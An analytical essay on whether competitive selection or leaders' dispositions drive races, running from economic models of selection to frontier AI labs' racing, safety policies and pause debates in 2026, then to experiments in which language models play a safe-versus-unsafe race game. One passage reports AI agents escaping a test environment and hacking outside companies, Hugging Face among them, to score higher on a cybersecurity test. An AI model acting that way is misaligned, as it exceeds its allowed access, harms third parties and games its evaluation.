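Selection occurs when competition keeps or promotes those who behave in certain ways, whatever their motives. If competition quickly removes everyone who behaves differently, the motives of those who remain may explain very little. A small firm that spends more than its rivals may not survive the year, but a government that builds fewer weapons than its rival usually survives, so its leaders have some room to act on their own beliefs.

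### Survival without foresight

Economists usually assume that firms try to make as much profit as they can. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could predict much of what happens in a market without this assumption, because only firms that make a profit survive, whether their owners are clever, greedy or lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned their route.

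Interviews can therefore miss the effects of competition. In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he hasn't changed his workforce. But firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, every company in an industry could truthfully say that competition had never made it drop a safety test, while the companies that had always tested least took over the market.

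Alchian allowed that people act with purpose. He thought that firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and that imitation plays the part in an economy that heredity plays in biology. He also noted that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Selection therefore speeds up a relaxed industry only once a firm tries going faster.

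### Budgets and random traders

The economist Gary Becker made a related argument about consumers in 1962. Suppose a household has $10 for groceries and splits it at random between onions and everything else. When onions cost $1 each, it buys five on average. If the price doubles, it can afford at most five and buys two and a half on average. As *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains, demand falls because the household has a fixed budget, regardless of its preferences. Similarly, a company with enough money for six months of work can't spend a year on safety tests, whoever runs it.

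Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, describes the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not really eliminated rationality, because he assumed that consumers take prices as given.

Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder went further in 1993 and built a whole market of "zero-intelligence" traders, who chose their prices at random. Six buyers each had a private value for every unit they could buy, and six sellers each had a private cost for every unit they could sell. Any trader could name a price at any time, and a sale took place when a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. Some of the random traders could name any price up to 200, while the others could not name a price at which they would lose money. Gode and Sunder compared both kinds with human traders by measuring the gains from trade as a share of the largest possible gains. Duffy (2004) gives the averages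 in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*.

| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|
| Humans | 97.6% |
| Random, but unable to trade at a loss | 98.7% |
| Random, with no such limit | 78.3% |

Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a mistake in their software. But random prices do so little harm because the price only decides how the buyer and seller divide the gain from a sale. If a buyer values something at 120 and it costs the seller 60, a sale creates a gain of 60 at any price. The total gain depends on who trades, and buyers with higher values tend to trade first because they can bid higher.

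The result comes from limits on what each trader can do, not from selection, since nobody in this market goes bankrupt or copies a winner. Critics disagree with Gode and Sunder about the source of the most important limit, the ban on losses. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that a market can stop people from spending money they don't have, but can't stop a buyer from paying 100 for something worth only 80 to her, because nobody else knows what it is worth to her. On their view, Gode and Sunder built a small amount of self-interest into the traders by banning losses. If so, the jump from 78.3% to 98.7% measures the effect of a disposition.

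This objection seems right for a single trade. Over time, an institution can enforce something similar, since a firm that keeps trading at a loss eventually runs out of money. How much the firm's own good sense matters depends on how long that takes.

The random traders also did worse on prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices within a trading period typically varied about five times as much among random traders as among people. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Duffy describes an experiment by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox that is closer to an expensive race. Sellers had to pay a large cost if they took part, without knowing how many others would. People did worse than in the ordinary market, and random traders did much worse than people. Judgement matters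 more when a player has to guess whether rivals will enter.

### Where people have little choice

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn used selection to defend rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends. Psychologists had shown that people often don't choose that way. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they answered that the theory need not describe anyone's thoughts. In some settings, we can work out people's interests from their position, and the pattern of behaviour stays the same when other people take their place. Satz and Ferejohn thought the theory was "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

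One of their examples is a peasant close to starvation, who has to avoid risk whatever his temperament. Another is a political party, whose behaviour is easier to predict than a voter's because a party that ignores what wins elections loses power. A voter can vote for almost any reason without losing anything. Rational choice theory therefore predicts behaviour best when people's options are most limited.

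Their argument also explains why replacing the leaders, as in the replacement test, should not stop a race if the new leaders would lose their positions by slowing down. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, distinguishes why a pattern of behaviour began from why it is robust. For example, two founders' dislike of each other could start a race that selection would keep going after both had retired.

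### Honest labs and false discoveries

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's model in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* shows how selection can worsen a whole field's research methods even when no one is dishonest. In the model, a hundred labs test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. The labs differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives, which are results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis. Labs that put in more effort run fewer studies. When labs test new ideas, they can publish only positive results.

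At the starting level of effort, a lab detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. If a lab makes the least possible effort and still detects 80% of true hypotheses, the model's equations give a false-positive rate of 67%. The table shows what each kind of lab would publish, on average, in 1,000 rounds.

| | Studies | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 625 | 50 | 28 |
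| Careless lab | 1,000 | 80 | 600 |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers. It even makes more true discoveries, though nobody can easily tell them from the false ones.

In each round, one lab closes and a new one opens. The new lab inherits the methods of a lab that has published a lot, with occasional small random changes. Average effort falls over time and false discoveries come to dominate. Labs close because they are old, so careful methods disappear only because fewer new labs inherit them. Checking other labs' results slows this decline but doesn't stop it, even when a lab whose result fails a check loses 100 times what it gains from a new finding.

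Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure did not improve, although methodologists had complained about it since 1962. Selection could explain why the complaints had so little effect, but scientists may also have knowingly run small studies to publish more, and the reviews are consistent with both explanations.

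### Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the selection argument its best-known popular form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander argues that when people compete hard enough for one thing, anyone who sacrifices some other value to get more of it outcompetes those who refuse. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, and nobody is ahead. In one of his examples, rats on a crowded island stop making art because the rats that spend all their time looking for food leave more descendants.

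In another example, a thousand fish farms share one lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. An owner who switches off the filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others then switch theirs off too, and every farm ends up earning nothing.

The rats who make art die out, but a fish farm that keeps its filter still makes a profit until 700 other farms have switched theirs off. Until then, nothing forces its owner to follow, and a contented owner could carry on at $699 a month. The early part of the collapse therefore depends on owners who want more money or who copy those who have more, and only the last part happens whatever the owners want.

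Alexander lists several things that can keep competition from destroying other values, including spare resources, physical limits and agreements between competitors.

### When selection is strong

Selection also needs frequent turnover and newcomers who copy the survivors. Suppose half the firms in a large industry are careful, and careful firms are twice as likely to fail as reckless ones. A new firm replaces each one that fails. The table shows the share of firms that are careful after ten and twenty years.

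| Yearly chance of failure | How new firms decide | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if careful, 10% if reckless | Copy a random survivor | 24% | 9% |
| 2% if careful, 1% if reckless | Copy a random survivor | 47% | 45% |
| 20% if careful, 10% if reckless | Toss a coin | 37% | 34% |

Careful firms are almost as common after twenty years as at the start if firms rarely fail. They never drop below a third of the industry if newcomers choose by coin toss instead of copying other firms.

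Copying also goes wrong when success is mostly luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins all day and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and studying the habits of the players who were ahead would teach nothing about how to win.

The number of competitors matters because some firm has to try the reckless method first. If each firm has a 5% chance of trying it, the chance that at least one will is 99% in an industry of a hundred firms but only 23% in an industry of five.

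For competition to select the racers, firms must also have little slack, meaning money they can spend without endangering their survival. If careful testing costs 3% of revenue, a firm that would otherwise make a 2% profit can't afford it for long, but one that would make 20% can.

If competition left large companies no slack, it would not matter who managed them. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested this in *Managing with Style* (2003) by following about 500 senior managers who moved between large American companies. The managers took recognisable habits with them. Some bought other companies wherever they went, and others preferred to borrow less. Managers with business degrees were more aggressive on average, and older generations were more cautious.

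However, companies do not hire managers at random. A board that wants to expand may look for a manager known for expansion, and the company might have expanded under a different manager too. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce looked at companies whose chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the business, such as death or illness. Those companies' policies then changed no more than usual. Policies changed unusually sharply after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Large companies therefore seem able to choose between policies, but the board may be making that choice more than the manager is.

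### A race between a few rich companies

A race between four or five rich companies meets few of the conditions for strong selection. The companies seldom fail, and they have enough money to be careful. If the race ends for good when one of them succeeds, there is no later round from which the careful ones would have been eliminated. So selection is a poor explanation for why all of them race, and the people in charge have more freedom to do something else than a garage owner or a young scientist does.

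Leaders may have less of this freedom than it seems if the money comes from investors. A company that spends more than it earns has slack only while investors keep funding it, and they may stop if it falls behind. Its chief executive may also lose the job long before the company is in danger. How free these leaders are therefore depends on how quickly a board or investors could remove them, as well as on how much money the company has.

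Incentives can be strong even when selection is weak. Gan's three labs race hard although none of them ever goes bankrupt, because each wants the prize. But the prize affects only people who want it. In a crowded industry with thin margins, a leader who didn't care about winning would soon be gone, whereas in a rich company such a leader might stay for years and slow the company down. The structure of the contest therefore can't fully explain why a rich company races, and we also need to know why its leaders want to win.

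### How contests choose ambitious people

Companies and governments don't choose leaders at random, which is part of the answer. Suppose one person in ten is very ambitious, and these people are five times as likely as others to start on the path to the top and twice as likely to succeed at each of three promotions. The odds that a leader is very ambitious are then 40 to 9 (1/9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2). In this example, very ambitious people would make up 10% of the population but about 82% of its leaders.

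People can select themselves for overconfidence in a similar way. In the earlier contest, each company must spend 6 for a 50% chance at a prize of 10, so entering pays only if the chance of winning is above 60%. Suppose potential founders' estimates of their chances are evenly spread between 30% and 70%. The estimates are right on average, but only the quarter of founders who put their chances above 60% will enter. Every founder in the race is then overconfident, and a psychologist who tested them might conclude that overconfidence had caused the race.

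Promotion can favour gamblers even when gambling earns the company less on average. Suppose a company has ten cautious managers who each earn it 5, and ten gamblers who each have a 20% chance of earning it 20 and otherwise earn nothing. Each gambler earns only 4 on average. But there is an 89% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and if the company promotes its top performer, it will then promote a gambler.

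The institutions in these examples gather ambitious or reckless people at the top, where their dispositions can drive a race, without making anyone more ambitious or reckless. Replacing one of these leaders with a runner-up from the same promotions changes little, but an institution could change much more by choosing its leaders differently. For instance, if it judged managers over ten years instead of one, the gamblers' luck would have time to even out.

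Such a reform would take time to work. The people who rose under the old rules would still be in charge at first, as eager to win as before, and would probably help choose their successors.

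## The frontier AI companies: what has pushed them to race and to slow down

Some of the people who started the leading AI companies wrote down at the time why they wanted to win. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company, along with others that show how much the founders distrusted particular people.

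Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news. By September 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear each other too. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could use AI to create a dictatorship, but they objected to a company structure that would let Musk do the same. In the same email they asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. In private notes from 2017, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion.

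Lawyers chose these emails to win a case, so the emails are not a fair sample of what the founders thought. But the founders weren't writing for the public, which makes the emails better evidence of their motives than an essay or an interview. The structure of the contest doesn't explain this first step very well. DeepMind had few serious rivals in 2015, and OpenAI's founders created another because they feared what would happen if DeepMind won. In Armstrong's model, an extra team like this adds danger even if its founders mean well.

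Others later followed the same reasoning. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that month he registered his own AI company, xAI.

### Why build something you think is dangerous?

Amodei has stated his reasons most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that he came to believe developers could change the chance of disaster. A careful company could publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and its good practices would attract talented people, which would push other companies to match those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

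Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Competition for recruits can therefore reward companies for taking care, but only when recruits can see and value the practice. The evidence for this is Amodei's own account.

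In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer. Like the fear of ageing, these experiences are personal reasons to want powerful AI soon, but not to be the first to build it.

Amodei argues for being first because a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards. He admits that a company that is ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz builds on these admissions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the best current safety practice is far from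 adequate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good safety practice is at the leading companies, which Amodei's sincerity doesn't settle.

### Money, customers and Washington

Whatever the founders wanted, they soon needed more money than donors would give. In 2018 Musk told OpenAI's other founders that competing with Google would take billions of dollars a year. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the next year and took $1 billion from Microsoft. By September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a path to a valuation of over $2 trillion. The company warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

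Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth. A slowdown would also hurt people who have never invested directly in an AI company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI. A government that wants rising share prices therefore has its own reason to dislike a slowdown, even if it does not care which company wins.

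There is less direct evidence about customers. Amodei thinks some of them reward responsible practices, as recruits do. But a business that buys a more capable system gets nearly all the benefit and bears very little of the risk of a catastrophe, so its position is roughly that of a driver who wants an old car to pass its emissions test.

The American government has mostly encouraged speed. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* says the July 2025 plan made winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that American officials rejected global governance of AI at the February 2026 summit. Company leaders use the same argument about winning the race. Amodei, for example, opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian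 states must not build powerful AI first. It is hard to tell how much the government's talk pushes the companies to race and how much it gives them a respectable reason for what they would do anyway.

### Safety policies with an eye on rivals

The companies' safety policies show how they expect to behave under pressure. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

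Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the danger would then be small. The company had also promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it went further and dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

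Each clause is sensible for the company that wrote it, but if every company has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them, like the most reckless player in Polborn's model. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. Two companies that both kept such a promise could not lower each other's standards, so any decline would have to begin with a developer that had made no such promise.

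These policies are also better evidence of competitive pressure than most public statements, because a company does not gain admiration by writing down when it would be less careful.

### From the July statement to the November delay

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

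A week later, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the whole field.

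The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The people with the most control over the pace were therefore saying publicly that none of them could control it alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. As in a Stag Hunt, it helps each party to know that the others want restraint, and that the others know it wants restraint too.

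Amodei published the first of his two essays in mid-September. He argued for slowing down because AI was becoming more able to build its successors, and because he thought the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators, but left limits on speed to be settled through coordination.

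Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. AI stocks fell that week. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering, but the company still sought private funding.

The companies found it easier to express agreement in public than to make an agreement with each other. Amodei pointed out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, which stops shops from fixing prices, also makes it risky for rivals to agree to develop a product more slowly.

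On September 29 the government brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The vice president said that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

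Basu writes that OpenAI presented a range of more independent AI products on the same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks on Hugging Face and others.

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones.

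### Six weeks, or two to three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect on the wider race, with dangerous capabilities postponed by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, thinks the project's estimate is slightly too low.

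Both may be right, because a company can give up six weeks of its lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. The days of delay also don't measure the main benefit Amodei hoped for, since a better-protected and better-aligned model could be safer even if it arrived on the original date.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would repeat with each new frontier model. If Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

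Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. The group estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. On its own, Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the wait that Amodei would accept under a common rule. He describes the shorter wait as an experiment, so part of the gap may be caution about an untried procedure. The rest roughly measures how much competition shortens the wait at a company whose leader says he wants to slow down.

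### How the three accounts fare

If the structure of the contest drives the race, leaders should favour slowing down together but slow down little on their own. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Martin says the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if the companies lack only this assurance, they are in a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Verification could end a Stag Hunt, while ending a Prisoner's Dilemma also requires penalties or a long enough future in which to punish a breach.

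Leaders' calls for general restraint don't show whether their companies are in an assurance game or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a company in either would want its rivals to slow down. By early December, nearly three months after the leaders agreed with each other, they had announced no common limit on speed. This is slight evidence against the view that they lack only assurance, though competition law, an unwilling government and Chinese rivals could also explain it.

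Institutional incentives explain the safety policies, the share sales and an Accord that asks for audits but no delay fairly well. They also help explain the events of November 2023, the closest the industry has come to a replacement test. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being candid with it, and soon brought in Emmett Shear, who had publicly argued for slowing AI down a great deal. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Loyalty to Altman surely mattered too, but the episode shows that a new leader may get very little time, even in a company too rich for selection to eliminate.

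Incentives explain the companies' restraint in 2026 less well. Anthropic delayed its training in the same season that it gained public shareholders. The delay may have served those shareholders, because thieves who copied a model would take away much of its value. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack also protected the company from further embarrassment. Even if both decisions served the companies' interests, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that investors always force companies to go as fast as they can.

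Dispositions explain the start of the race better than what followed. Fear of Hassabis, and later of Altman and Musk, helped turn one leading laboratory into several. But Altman, Amodei and Musk all run companies at or near the front of the race, even though they differ greatly in temperament and in what they say about danger. Anthropic has publicly restrained itself more than the others, which may reflect its leaders' beliefs. It may also reflect its lead, since a company that is ahead can wait with less risk of falling behind.

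None of these accounts easily explains the timing. The leaders, their investors and the contest were much the same in September as in the spring, but the technology looked more dangerous after AI agents had attacked real companies and begun to do much of the work of AI research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger can move firms from racing to pacing even if their preferences and the rules stay the same. The events of 2026 look like a hesitant start to such a move.

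### Does restraint serve the leader?

Critics suspect commercial motives behind the calls to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The Executive Brief reports similar reactions to Anthropic's earlier call for a global pause mechanism. The economist Francesco Bianchi thought it convenient for a market leader to ask others to freeze the status quo. Another economist, Luis Garicano, suspected that frontier companies want to keep out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these models threaten their profits.

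The timing fits the charge of self-interest. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind, and he came to favour it when Anthropic was ahead. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have been wasted. This is plausible, but a self-interested leader might say the same thing.

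Other facts fit the charge less well. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. The leaders of companies that trailed Anthropic agreed with him, although a freeze would have kept them behind. But agreeing required no sacrifice from them, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept in a binding rule.

A company's actions can distinguish the two explanations better than its statements. A leading company that only wanted to hold back rivals would support rules that burden them more than itself, and would keep its own training on schedule until those rules arrived. Anthropic delayed its training, which is some evidence against the cynical explanation. But the delay was short, and the company gave up very little if it would have needed the time for security anyway.

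A self-serving proposal may still be good. The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the battleship race although its tonnage ratio favoured Britain and the United States. But Japanese resentment of that ratio helped end the treaty, so a rule on the pace of AI development that keeps today's leaders ahead may not last.

### Should one company pause alone?

In the autumn of 2026 this question divided people who agreed about the danger. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Moloch essay, attacked a position he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), SURA holds that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect others to continue, and that safety-minded employees should resign.

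Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks much of humanity's hope lies in Plan C, in which the most careful companies build a lead and use it to work on safety just before AI becomes truly dangerous. He argues that if those companies stop now, or their most worried employees leave, the lead will pass to people who care less about safety. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that costly precautions require a lead and some market power, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up.

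Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C amounts to claiming that "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. Every company can say this about itself, as OpenAI's founders did when comparing themselves with Google. Alexander answered, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that they might fail to arrange one.

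Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander criticized a version of the unilateral pause that is too easy to attack. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he defends a limited or conditional pause. One company stops its capabilities work, on terms it defines, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

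A company has a stronger case for stopping if it will restart unless its rivals follow. Suppose it gains 9 from a joint slowdown and loses 30 if it stops for good while its rivals carry on. It should then stop only if the chance that they will follow is above 30/(30 + 9), or 77%. If it tries a short pause instead and loses only 1 when nobody follows, a chance above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, is enough. The condition also changes what rivals can gain. They can race on and win if the company stops for good, but if it will soon restart, they have to choose between slowing together and racing together.

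Somebody has to decide whether the others have followed, which is difficult because a rival might announce a pause that is just the usual gap between two training runs. Irving argues that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, so he doubts that they would find it easier to promise "we'll pause if you do" than to pause. But under his plan, the company would have to make a similar judgement when deciding whether to resume. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could help, if rivals accept them and let them report what they see.

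Anthropic's six-week delay resembles Irving's limited pause in that the company chose the terms and kept its researchers working. But Amodei justified the delay mainly by Anthropic's own need for better security and alignment, so a rival that continues at full speed has not clearly refused an offer to slow down together.

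## Language models as competitors

The people who run AI companies bring fear, ambition and old grudges to the contest. A language model, an AI system that learns to predict text from human writing, has no career or body to protect, so putting models into the same contest as people is an extreme version of the replacement test. If the models race too, human fear and ambition were not necessary for racing, at least in that contest.

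In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people. Two copies of the same model ran rival companies and chose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% for Gemini-3-Flash to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

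So a player without a career or a hated rival can race harder than people do. But the payoffs did not force anyone to race, because other models mostly held back under the same rules. The models are also less free of human psychology than Gode and Sunder's random traders, since they learned from text full of human rivalry.

### Responses to danger and to rivals

The models differed just as much in how they responded to a change in the rules. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe under each cap on the risk of a setback, alongside the earlier figures for people. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

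| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Both choices suited the pair. A regulator who made racing more dangerous for the winner would have slowed Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini models but hardly affected the two GPT models. How much the rule matters depends on who is playing, as it did when Proto's team sorted players by intelligence.

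Pham and colleagues also looked at which facts about a race best predicted a player's next choice. For people, the best predictor was the rival's last move, which carried 48% of the predictive weight. It carried a similar share for Claude Sonnet 5 (51%) but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the two companies carried 44%. For Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the best predictor was the cap on risk.

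Both copies of Claude Opus 5 were following the cap, so each copy's last move revealed which cap applied and therefore what the other would do next. As a result, the rival's last move carried 43% of the weight, which could be mistaken for tit for tat.

People also varied much more than any one model. When the researchers grouped similar races, they found eleven patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Watching one copy of a model can therefore tell us much more about other copies than watching one person tells us about other people. In a crowd, cautious people partly offset reckless ones, but a thousand copies of a reckless model would include no cautious ones to do the same.

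### One sentence about the boss

In some races, the prompt describing the model's situation and task also included a sentence about the company executive's attitude to risk. The six versions of this persona were based on the six gambles in the human experiment, which had not predicted how people would race. Among the models tested with all six versions, switching from the most cautious persona to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

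The comparison is not quite fair, because the human result measures how people play, while the models were given something close to an instruction. To match that, an experimenter would have to tell people to play as a gambler would, and they might well do so.

The next table comes from races with three to five players. It shows how often two models chose Unsafe with each kind of persona.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano, leading or tied for the lead | GPT-5-nano, in last place | GPT-5.4-nano, leading or tied for the lead |
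|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% | 84% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Middling | 41% | 33% | 96% |
| Daring | 63% | 50% | 99% |

With no persona or a cautious one, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place than in the lead, as the "falling behind" account of human players would predict. With a daring persona, it took more risks in the lead. An unsafe move takes a company further than a safe one, so the copies that had already chosen Unsafe most often tended to be in front, and leading may not itself have made them bolder. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which followed its persona almost entirely.

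### Can the models follow the game?

A model can answer "Unsafe" in the correct format without working out who is ahead. Pham and colleagues checked this with 685 answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules and every time when looking up the payoff for a single round. But it was right only 37% of the time when working out the current state of the race, 22% when updating that state after a move, and 17% when calculating an expected payoff.

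This model's choices also depended on details that should not matter. It never chose Unsafe under any cap when the prompt described the game as a technology race, but it chose Unsafe about a third of the time under some other stories with identical rules. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and the story affected the model's choices only when P meant Safe.

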